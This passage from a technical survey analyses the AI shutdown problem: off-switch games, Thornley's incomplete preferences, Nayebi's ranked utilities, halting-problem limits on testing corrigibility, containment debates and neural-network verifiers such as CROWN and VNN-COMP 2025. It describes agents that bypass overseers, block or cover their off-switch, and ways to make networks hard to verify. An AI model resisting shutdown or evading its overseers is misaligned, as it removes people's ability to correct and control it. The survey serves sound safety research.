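| 0.60 | 1.20 | 6.0 | 44% |
| 0.80 | 5.60 | 8.0 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 8.90 | 9.5 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |

An agent that learns its operator's preferences well moves down this table. It therefore defers least when it is most confident, which is a problem if that confidence is misplaced.

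*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the calculation to any belief about U and any pattern of human mistakes. It models an error-prone human as a rational player who, with some probability, has the opposite utility function. The agent's best action depends on five numbers: the probability that U is positive, the average of U when positive and when negative, and the human's reliability in each case.

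An agent will bypass an overseer who catches every harmful action if that overseer also blocks too many good ones. In the original example, if the overseer blocks a fraction f of the good actions, waiting is worth 6(1 − f). When f exceeds 0.8, waiting is worth less than acting, so the agent bypasses the overseer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had modelled a more specific human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. They also assumed that the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait then becomes

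Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to U. The second is what the agent would lose if the overruling were random. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch.

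A designer could preserve the incentive to accept shutdown by making the agent less certain than its evidence warrants, but the agent would be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more deferential than that lost more value when it had more options.

### When the human and the agent see different things

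In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. The human and the agent still share one payoff, and both know the rules, but each sees only part of the situation.

A perfectly rational human may not be enough to make an agent accept shutdown when each has information the other lacks. In an invented example, an agent proposes a software update. The agent can see whether the update is routine or experimental, and the human can see whether the server is idle or busy. All four combinations are equally likely, and neither can tell the other what they see.

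| | Server idle | Server busy |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update | +10 | +6 |
| Experimental update | +10 | −12 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the human approves the update when the server is idle. When the server is busy, the update is worth −3 on average, so the human refuses. This plan is worth 5. The agent does better if it installs routine updates at once, for an average of 8, and waits only with experimental ones. The human, who knows the plan, can infer from a request that the update is experimental, and approves it only if the server is idle. Experimental updates are then worth 5 on average, and the whole plan is worth 6.5.

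The best plan therefore bypasses the switch half the time, even though the human never makes a mistake given what they know. If the human could also see the type of update, always waiting would be worth 6.5 too. But telling the human more, or the agent less, can reduce the agent's incentive to wait, because waiting is itself a signal, according to Nayebi's summary of findings by Garber and colleagues.

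### Agents with incomplete preferences

The agents discussed so far can compare any two outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers making ten widgets to making five if both runs end at noon, but has no preference between a run that ends at noon and one that ends at midnight, whatever it makes in each.

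Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. A small bonus for either option makes an indifferent agent prefer it, which is why θ had to be exact. An agent with incomplete preferences still has no preference when one option improves slightly. Thornley proves that this pattern, together with some other conditions, leads the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probabilities of longer and shorter runs.

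Suppose a run is worth 4 if the operator shuts the agent down early and 10 otherwise, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The agent can block the button, which raises the probability of avoiding early shutdown to 0.95 but subtracts 1 from the run's value.

Ordinary agent, without blocking: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7
Ordinary agent, with blocking: 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 9 = 8.7

The ordinary agent blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Blocking reduces the payoff of the short run from 4 to 3 and that of the long run from 10 to 9. Since blocking is worse in both comparisons, the agent does not block the button.

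The guarantee holds only if blocking the button has a drawback for the agent. If blocking it saved the agent some work, blocking would be better in both comparisons and the agent would do it. The theorem shows that the agent won't make sacrifices to resist shutdown, but the agent might still disable a switch by accident or for convenience. The theorem also doesn't ensure that the agent stops when asked, which needs separate training.

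*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) weakens Thornley's requirements, which correspond to the first three Soares desiderata. Its version applies only in specified circumstances and covers any shutdown request. It also drops the ban on causing requests, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage its own shutdown.

Some arguments that capable agents will resist control also don't apply to Thornley's proposal. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent with almost any settled goal loses something whenever people can override it. His argument assumes complete preferences, and he acknowledges that it doesn't cover Thornley's agents.

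### Nayebi's ranked utilities

Nayebi keeps the utility function but builds it from five parts, ranked by weight. He first proves that an ordinary reward function cannot meet all of the Soares desiderata in every environment where the agent can shut down, rewire its own reward, and reach catastrophic states that the reward function scores as good. He then analyses a version of the partially observable game in which the agent can also send messages.

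| Utility | Definition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | +1 if the agent waits for approval, −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off | Deference |
| U2 | Minus the change the agent causes, compared with doing nothing, in the probability that the switch works | Access to the switch |
| U3 | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise | Truthfulness |
| U4 | Minus the average change it causes, compared with doing nothing, in a set of side measures; between −1 and 0 | Low impact |
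| U5 | The value of the task, between −B and B | Usefulness |

The side measures in U4 might include whether the power supply is intact or whether the agent's own values have changed. The agent maximises

α1·U1 + α2·U2 + α3·U3 + α4·U4 + α5·U5, with α1 > α2 > α3 > α4 > α5 > 0

and the weights must satisfy three gaps:

α1 > α3 + α4/2 + B·α5
α3 > α4/2 + B·α5
α4 > (2B / |c|)·α5

where c is the smallest non-zero penalty that U4 can give. If B = 1 and c = −0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three. An agent that acts without approval then scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, even if everything else goes perfectly. An agent that waits scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task. Waiting always wins, whatever the agent believes about the human.

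Nayebi's first theorem avoids the difficulties of the earlier games because every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, and has the smallest possible impact. It pursues the task only within those limits. The proof of the minimal-impact condition assumes that the agent can always send a truthful message that has no impact.

His second theorem allows for errors. Let ε_model be the error in the learned utility, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best one. Then, for a single round,

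Pr(failure) ≤ C·(ε_ctrl + 4·ε_model)

C = 1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2 + 1/Δ3
Δ1 = 2α1 − 2α3 − α4 − 2B·α5
Δ2 = 2α3 − α4 − 2B·α5
Δ3 = |c|·α4 − 2B·α5

Failure means that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies, or has more than the minimum impact. With the weights above, the three margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, so C is 3.2. If the error term in brackets is 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 3.2 percent.

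### Testing the premises

The paper's abstract describes ε as a mean-squared error, which training commonly reduces, but the theorem uses a much stronger measure, defining ε_model as the largest error on any history. Suppose the learned utility is wrong by 10 on one history in a million and exact on the rest. Its mean-squared error is 0.0001, but its worst-case error is 10, and the bound on the probability of failure becomes 128, which rules out nothing. Histories with genuine shutdown requests may be among the rare ones where the error is large. Applying the theorem therefore requires bounding the error on every history, which is itself a verification problem.

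Nayebi's third theorem covers T rounds, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per round. It requires each margin to exceed

2·B_max·γ / (1 − γ), where B_max = α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + B·α5

The margin Δ3 is at most α4, since |c| is at most 1. B_max is more than 4α4, since the first three weights are all larger than α4. So α4 must exceed 8α4·γ/(1 − γ), which requires γ < 1/9. The condition on Δ1 lowers the limit to 1/11, because it forces α1 to rise to nearly twice α4 as γ approaches 1/11. Reinforcement learning commonly uses values of γ around 0.99. Clipping the rewards might allow a larger γ, but someone would have to show that the gaps remain after clipping.

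The bound on failure also includes a factor that grows with the number of rounds:

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

For ten rounds at γ = 0.1, already slightly more than the conditions allow, this factor is about 1.1 billion, and a smaller γ makes it larger. The factor is so large because an agent that discounts this steeply loses almost nothing by misbehaving in round ten, so even a policy that falls only a tiny amount short of the best one can misbehave then. These limits follow arithmetically from the theorem's stated conditions in the version published in February 2026. Nayebi doesn't report them.

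Two other parts of the theorem are weak for similar reasons. The theorem measures loss of human control on a scale from 0 to 1. Provided no failure occurs, the probability that the loss ever exceeds a level λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.9 and ten rounds, this bound is 96 percent. The guarantee that the human benefits overall requires the task's expected value to be at least B in every safe history. Since B is also the most the task can yield, the expected value must be exactly B, and the formula for the permitted error then gives zero.

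Some of the apparent conclusions are assumptions built into the game. Choosing OFF stops the agent under the rules, so the halting mechanism is assumed. Sub-agents are safe because the action that creates them copies the agent's values. The theorems mainly show that waiting and telling the truth outweigh the task. The February version fixes the circular definition of a functional button by defining the shutdown states as those in which the agent is off. Nayebi also states there that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models.

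### From utility functions to trained networks

Conitzer sketches a theorem for agents whose goal is to be shut down. Developers keep the AI in an inner sandbox, with a stronger one around it. The AI breaks out of the inner sandbox and presses its shutdown button as soon as it can, before it is capable of anything dangerous. Conitzer notes that for this to work, developers would have to anticipate every dangerous capability when they design the inner sandbox, and the AI's capabilities couldn't jump past the stage where it can press the button but can't yet do anything dangerous. People would also have to refrain from pushing ahead after a shutdown, and the AI would have to correctly pursue the goal its developers intended.

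Apart from the results on Q-learning and Sarsa, which concern learning algorithms, these theorems assume an agent with a given utility function or pattern of preferences. Nobody has proved that a trained network is such an agent.

Some utility function always fits a network's behaviour, because one can assign 1 to whatever the network does and 0 to everything else. Clark similarly points out that formal measures of goal-directedness can certify that behaviour is close to maximising a candidate function, but not that the function is the agent's own. He considers it an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

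The best reply is that designers can use the theorems to decide what to aim for, even if no network ever meets their assumptions exactly. Nayebi suggests using his framework as a guide to what developers should estimate, and Thornley's condition describes a pattern they could train for. The theorems show that compensating an agent for having its off-switch pressed doesn't make it maintain the switch, and that an agent that defers only because it is uncertain may stop deferring as it learns.

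Stating a design target does not prove that a trained agent meets it. To prove that an agent meets Thornley's condition, for example, someone would have to start from the network's weights and cover every history in which the agent could run longer by making a small sacrifice.

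## Why no general test exists, and which cases remain decidable

No program can determine, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever resist shutdown. The proof is short, and it rules out less than some papers have claimed.

### From halting to resistance

The proof starts from Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to find an algorithm that determines, for any program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose such an algorithm, D, existed. A programmer could then write a program G that takes a program's code and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own code as input. G loops forever if D reports that the program halts, and halts if D reports that it doesn't. When G runs on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what D reports. This means D is wrong about G, so D cannot exist.

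Nayebi carries this result over to corrigibility. For shutdown, the construction takes any program P and turns it into an agent:

1. At each step, the agent runs one more step of P in its own memory.
2. While P is still running, the agent does nothing else, and it stops if anyone asks it to.
3. If P halts, the agent covers its off-switch.

In an environment where nobody presses the button, this agent covers the switch if and only if P halts. A test for resistance would therefore determine whether P halts. Since anyone can mechanically build such an agent from any program, the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

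Nayebi also proves that a more powerful overseer would face the same limit if the agents had the same power. Even an overseer that could always correctly determine whether an ordinary program halts could not judge every agent with the same ability.

Pérez-Acle (2026) explains in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that the impossibility is one-sided. If an agent covers its switch after a million steps, anyone can confirm this by running it that long, but a million steps without a violation don't show that the next step will be safe. One of his examples is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. The program passed all his bounded tests, the longest of which ran for a million steps.

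Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction arises in adversarially constructed programs rather than typical ones. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary software, but it may not hold for trained agents, which are not random programs.

### Rice's theorem

The same difficulty affects almost every question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the function a program computes, meaning a property that some programs have and others lack.

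Compliance is an example. We can write a program that first runs P, whatever history it receives, and then behaves like a compliant agent. If P halts, the program outputs STOP whenever someone requests it. Otherwise it never outputs anything, so it doesn't comply. A general test for compliance would again reveal whether P halts.

Rice's theorem applies only to a program's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that facts about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, remain decidable. An algorithm can therefore check whether a program has a particular form, such as a loop that reads the button before every step. If someone has proved that all programs of that form stop when asked, passing the check is enough to show that the program will stop when asked.

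This matters most for inheritance, because an agent that can write code can start almost any program. No gate can admit exactly the programs that people can switch off. But Pérez-Acle points out that a gate doesn't have to classify every program, as long as it has a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. For example, a gate could admit only programs that run inside a watchdog with a proof. It would turn away some harmless programs, and some of these need not be long. Pérez-Acle shows that any sound set of rules that takes n bits to write down omits an acceptable program of about n bits.

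### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar construction to argue that containment is impossible, and its 2021 journal version drew wide press coverage. The paper defines containment as blocking a program when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and otherwise letting it run. Its example program, HaltHarm, runs a Turing machine, an abstract computer with unlimited tape for memory, and then runs a routine that harms people. HaltHarm does harm exactly when the Turing machine halts, so no algorithm can decide harm for every program.

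Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it must be able to simulate any Turing machine, with the state of the world as its input. They reject verifying only a restricted class of programs because they think a machine limited in this way could not help with epidemics or climate change.

But a system's ability to run any program doesn't make all its properties undecidable. The ten-line watchdog can run any process, and its proof still holds as long as each step returns. The HaltHarm proof itself assumes that simulating the Turing machine does no harm, because the simulation is isolated from the outside world, which is a form of containment.

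The definition also requires the strategy to let every harmless program run. Without that requirement, a strategy could prevent all harm by blocking every program, despite undecidability. The theorem rules out a test that is both sound and complete, but not a sound test that sometimes blocks a harmless program.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a rebuttal from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The response adds that designers could build a capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, but concedes that a program can be predictable in principle and still too complex to predict in practice.

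Undecidability cannot apply to a single agent in a single environment. The answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. The difficulty is finding out which, and nobody has done so for the agent that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture.

### Building only from parts that halt

Nayebi lists restricting agents to a decidable class as one way around his theorem, but doubts that people would accept the restriction. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue for such a restriction. They would build systems only from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They also want every system to reach a final state in a finite number of steps.

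An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a simple design of this kind. A judge function examines each of a network's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless dummy output. If the network and the judge always halt, the combined system never produces an output the judge would reject. If a shutdown request arrives as a signal on a wire, the judge is easy to write because it only has to reject every output except STOP while the signal is on. The proof then depends on the judge and requires no facts about the network's weights.

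Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge the main difficulty for richer properties. The judge must also run on every output, and the dummy outputs make the system less accurate. An agent that calls the network in a loop might run forever, so the designers would need something like a counter that forces it into a final state. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a utility penalty for running too long would reduce what the system can do over time.

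They also claim that other properties become decidable once halting is decidable, but this is true only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Consider an agent that receives a whole number n, runs a program P for n steps, and resists shutdown if P has halted by then. The agent finishes for every n. But it resists for some n if and only if P halts, so no algorithm can decide, for every P, whether the agent ever resists.

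### A network alone is a finite function

A language model with fixed precision and a fixed context length has a finite number of possible inputs. In principle, an algorithm could run the network on each input and check the result, so every property of its input-output behaviour is decidable.

Checking every input is infeasible in practice. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens has (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000 possible full-length inputs. A computer that had checked 10^18 inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

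A proof can sometimes avoid this enumeration, as the proof for the small card-number network did. But a trained network may not allow such a shortcut, and verification is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks.

A time limit also makes questions about ordinary programs decidable. Running a program for T steps on a given input shows whether it does something forbidden in those steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. Suppose a checker always finished in well under T steps. A programmer could write an agent that runs the checker on the agent's own code, covers its switch if the result is "safe", and does nothing if the result is "unsafe". The agent would do this within the time limit, so the checker would be wrong.

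That argument applies only to an agent large enough to run the checker. A network of fixed size may be too small to contain its own verifier, so the argument does not show that such networks are hard to verify.

### Tools and external memory

When an agent can write files and read them back, the system includes those files as well as the network. A Turing machine consists of a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. A network can compute the table, and the files can serve as the tape. An agent with access to a command line can also write a program and run it.

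A Turing machine with a very small rule table can run for a very long time before it halts. Alfonseca and colleagues mention one with five working states and two symbols that takes 47,176,870 steps, and one with six states that takes more than 10^36534. A finite network can implement a table of this size, so if storage is unlimited, it can be part of a system whose behaviour is as hard to predict as any program's, and the halting reduction applies again.

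The finite memory of real computers is little help, because a machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. A single megabit gives about 2^1,000,000 states, while Melo and colleagues suggest a limit closer to 2^80.

Limiting the number of steps is more practical. An agent can read and write only a finite amount in H steps, so the number of possible runs is finite. If the specification sets a deadline, the proof needs to cover only a short horizon after the request. But the agent's state when the request arrives may depend on months of earlier operation. To cover all of those states, the proof needs an invariant like the watchdog's, or some other description of every state the agent can reach.

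### Is finite-horizon safety easy to decide?

Nayebi calls short horizons a "decidable island". He claims that for any agent and environment, a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the agent is safe for H steps, with only a small probability of error. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. He defines an agent as safe only if the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero.

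That definition makes the problem much harder than he claims. Take a logical formula with n variables, each of which can be true or false. Build an agent that tosses a coin to set each variable, evaluates the formula, and covers its off-switch if the formula comes out true. For "x and y", one of the four assignments works, so the risk is 25 percent. In general,

risk = (number of assignments that make the formula true) / 2^n

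The risk is exactly zero if and only if no assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether a formula has no such assignment is a standard coNP-complete problem, so deciding whether an agent's risk is exactly zero is coNP-hard. If Nayebi's proposition were correct, fast randomised algorithms would exist for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Most complexity theorists think it very unlikely that such algorithms exist.

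One could repair the claim by assuming a gap, so that the risk is either zero or at least some known amount g, but Nayebi's appendix does not assume this. Its algorithm runs the agent many times, adds random noise to each result to protect privacy, averages the noisy results, and outputs "SAFE" if the average is below 1/4. An agent that covers its switch in one run out of ten would usually pass. The appendix also guarantees only that the average is within 1/2 of the true probability, which is too loose for a threshold of 1/4, so even an agent with no risk could fail.

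With a gap of g and without the privacy noise, an agent that misbehaves with probability at least g will behave well in all of N independent runs with probability at most (1 − g)^N. For g of one in a million, this falls below 5 percent after about 3 million runs. For a formula with 100 variables that only one assignment makes true, the agent's risk is 2^−100, and the same test would need about 4 × 10^30 runs. Repeated trials in an environment that the verifier can simulate can therefore support a claim that the risk is below a stated level, but they cannot establish that it is zero.

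### Impossibility claims about general AI

Some newer impossibility results use definitions too narrow to rule out a provable off-switch. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three qualities in the title. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

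In the simplest version of the proof, a program queries the AI system about whether the program itself halts. If the answer is "yes", the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate system cannot answer "yes", because that would make the answer false. The program therefore stops. Anyone who assumes the system is accurate can prove this, but the system can never output this conclusion itself.

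None of these definitions concerns shutdown. An agent's accuracy about programs does not determine whether it can be switched off. The first version, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), invites the broader reading because it uses "safe" to mean never making a false claim. The definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, since failure on one contrived program violates it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions may allow all three qualities together. Their theorem means that a sound verifier will fail to certify some programs that its users can prove correct, a limitation that people who use incomplete tools already accept.

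Gumbau Mezquita concludes that "verifiably safe AGI" is out of reach. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can carry out any computation and modify itself without limit. He rules out a verifier that can judge every program, but accepts that safety is decidable for any one fixed, finite system, though checking it may be intractable. He argues against Melo and colleagues that this decidability doesn't extend to all finite configurations at once, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A developer who needs a proof about one configuration doesn't need that extension.

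His result on self-modification is more relevant to the problem of inheritance. It shows that, for certain update rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will preserve a safety property. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

That doesn't follow. Suppose an agent outputs STOP for every shutdown request and its version number for everything else, and each update adds one to the version number. Its behaviour changes with every update, but a proof by induction shows that it always complies. The update rule might still break other programs, as his theorem requires. More generally, designers could add a gate, outside the agent, that installs an update only after checking a proof that the new version complies. The gate would reject some harmless updates for lack of a proof, but every version it installed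 would comply, as long as the agent could not change or bypass the gate.

### Does every safe system have a proof?

Omohundro has argued that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety must exist. He relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms has a finite proof from those axioms.

The completeness theorem guarantees a proof only when a statement is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. A real agent takes steps numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The usual axioms of arithmetic describe these numbers, but they also hold in structures that contain additional, infinitely large numbers. Even if an agent never covers its switch at any ordinary step, the statement "it never covers its switch" could be false in one of those structures, and then the theorem doesn't provide a proof.

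For example, an agent could search for a contradiction in a set of axioms for arithmetic and cover its switch if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the agent is safe. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the agent is safe. Stronger axioms might prove it, but someone could then build an agent that searches for a contradiction in those.

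The halting reduction also shows that no fixed set of true axioms that a computer can list is enough to prove every safe agent safe. If one were, a verifier could run an agent while searching for a proof that it is safe. Eventually, either the agent would cover its switch or the search would find a proof, so the verifier would always reach the right answer. It could then be used to solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

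Omohundro's claim does hold when the number of possible runs is finite, as it is for a fixed horizon with finitely many inputs and coin tosses. A list of all the runs, with a check of each, is then a proof, but it can be too long to write out. For the language model with 1,000 tokens of context, the list would have 10^5000 entries.

Some systems have much shorter proofs, but probably not all do. A proof that the coin-tossing agent has zero risk also proves that no assignment makes its formula true. If every unsatisfiable formula had such a proof of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Omohundro accepts that complex systems can have large proofs and recommends designing systems to be easier to verify.

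## How neural network verifiers work and how far they reach

Neural network verifiers try to prove that a condition ψ on a network's outputs holds for every input in a set X, or to find a counterexample. X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input number, and ψ is usually a list of linear inequalities. Researchers most often study local robustness, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin define as a classifier giving the same, correct answer for every input within a distance ε of a given example.

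An off-switch can have this form too if the stop request is a number. The small network below takes as input a stop signal s, which is 1 when someone presses the button, and one other observation x between −1 and 1.

h1 = ReLU(x + s)
h2 = ReLU(x + s − 1)
m = h2 − h1 + 1.6s − 0.1

The system halts if the margin m is above 0. The specification, a simple case of compliance, is that if s = 1, then m > 0 for every x from −1 to 1. A tester who tried x = −1, 0 and 1 would get margins of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, but a proof also has to cover the values in between.

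A network that always halted would also pass, so a developer would want a second specification, that m is never above 0 when s = 0. This is easy to prove because at s = 0, h2 is always 0 and h1 is never negative, so m is at most −0.1.

### Why the worst case is hard

Fixing each ReLU in one of its two cases makes the network linear. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can then quickly find a counterexample or show that none exists for that combination of cases. The toy network has at most four combinations, but each added ReLU can double the number.

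In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Their proof, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe it, translates logical formulas into networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of test networks built in a similar way. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For the clause "a or b or not c", a hidden unit could compute

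ReLU(c − a − b)

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, as long as the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. The first output subtracts all such terms from 1, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Other units detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. For example, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 at both ends of the range and positive in between. The second output adds these up, and the specification requires it to be 0.

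If a verifier could always decide quickly whether such a network has a permitted input that makes its first output 1, it could also quickly solve any logical formula of this type, which is probably impossible. Vorobyov and Ilyushin add that the problem is at least as hard when smooth functions replace ReLU.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, though. Many networks are easier to verify because a verifier can compute limits on the outputs and use them to rule out large groups of combinations at once.

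### Intervals and lines

The simplest form of bound propagation gives every unit an interval. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b, and the inputs lie between l and u, then its results lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A positive weight gives its smallest result at the smallest input, and a negative weight gives its smallest result at the largest input. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0.

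For the toy network at s = 1:

x + s lies between 0 and 2, so h1 lies between 0 and 2
x + s − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1
m ≥ 0 − 2 + 1.6 − 0.1 = −0.5

The bound is correct but does not prove the specification, which requires m to be above 0. It combines h2 = 0, which happens only when x is 0 or less, with h1 = 2, which happens only when x = 1. No single x gives both values, but interval bounds do not track that both units depend on the same x.

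CROWN, a more precise method, keeps each bound as a linear function of the inputs. At s = 1 the input to h1 is never negative, so h1 is exactly x + 1. The input to h2 is x itself, which can have either sign, so no single line describes h2. Two lines can enclose it:

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1) / 2, for any slope λ between 0 and 1

CROWN starts from the output and works backward. Where a unit helps to raise m it uses the lower line, and where a unit lowers m it uses the upper one. Here that gives

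m ≥ λx − (x + 1) + 1.5 = 0.5 − (1 − λ)x

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 1, where it equals λ − 0.5. With a slope of λ = 0, the lower bound is −0.5, no better than the bound from intervals. With λ = 1, the two x terms cancel and m is at least 0.5 for every x, which proves the specification.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so a verifier can choose the most useful one. The α-CROWN method improves the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. In the toy network, raising the slope λ by 0.1 raises the bound by 0.1, and any slope above 0.5 completes the proof. A large network may have many thousands of slopes, and the search may not find the best combination, but the result is sound whenever the search stops.

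### Splitting the problem

When no choice of slopes is good enough, a verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately, a method called branch-and-bound. For the toy network, the natural split is at x = 0, where h2 changes from one case to the other.

If x ≥ 0, then h2 = x and m = 0.5
If x ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and m = 0.5 − x, which is at least 0.5

Both parts satisfy the specification, so the whole range does.

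Splitting also works with plain intervals, but needs more parts. The left half needs no further splitting. On the right half, a part of width w gets a bound of 0.5 − w, so a verifier that keeps halving must reach a width of 0.25 before every bound is positive. It ends up with five parts instead of two. In a network with hundreds of inputs, the number of parts can grow exponentially.

To avoid cutting up the input space, verifiers for large networks usually split on the case of a single ReLU. They must then use the condition that defines each part. Suppose a verifier sets h2 = 0 for the left part but still lets x range over the whole interval. The bound 0.5 − x then falls to −0.5 at x = 1, an input that doesn't belong to that part. The method called β-CROWN adds a multiple of the condition to the bound:

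m ≥ 0.5 − x + βx, for any β ≥ 0

This is true on the left part because βx is never positive there. With β = 1 the bound is 0.5 for every x, so the verifier no longer needs to restrict x. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this lets a graphics processor bound thousands of parts at once without solving a linear program for each.

Branch-and-bound makes a verifier complete for ReLU networks, because in the worst case it fixes every ReLU as active or inactive, which leaves nothing to approximate. Often it has to split only a few, since a unit whose input never changes sign in the permitted set, such as h1, needs no splitting. Such a unit is called stable.

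Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in how hard they are to verify. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), a designer could replace one stable unit with two unstable ones without changing any output. Kaulen and colleagues describe a program called Relusplitter that makes units unstable without changing the function the network computes. The strongest verifier in their competition settled 77.7 percent of the problems in the Relusplitter benchmark, and the second strongest settled 35 percent. A developer who wanted to make a network hard to verify could use the same technique.

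### When the signal is weak

Now suppose a fault can reduce the stop signal, so that s may be anything from 0.5 to 1. At s = 0.5 and x = 1, h1 is 1.5 and h2 is 0.5, which gives

m = 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.3

The network doesn't halt on this input, so the input is a counterexample. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, by moving the inputs in the direction that lowers the margin. From x = 0 and s = 0.75, raising x or reducing s lowers m, and continuing to do both leads to inputs on which the network doesn't halt.

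A developer can also use the counterexample to repair the specification. The difference h2 − h1 is never below −1, and equals −1 whenever x + s is at least 1. The worst margin for a given s is therefore 1.6s − 1.1, which is positive only if s is above 0.6875. The developer can either retrain the network or require the hardware to deliver a signal above 0.6875.

### The annual competition

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost and allowed at most six hours for each benchmark. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an unsettled instance earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150.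 Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance, so when tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to produce a valid counterexample.

Seven tools finished the 2025 competition. Participants voted to choose the regular track's 16 benchmarks, which contained 2,699 instances. The table uses the organisers' second scoring method, which accepts a counterexample that misses the violation by up to a millionth.

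| Tool | Instances settled | Share of all | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 95.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,425 | 89.8% | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,090 | 77.4% | 2 |
| CORA | 1,854 | 68.7% | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 59.1% | 0 |
| NNV | 1,082 | 40.1% | 19 |
| SobolBox | 1,057 | 39.2% | 437 |

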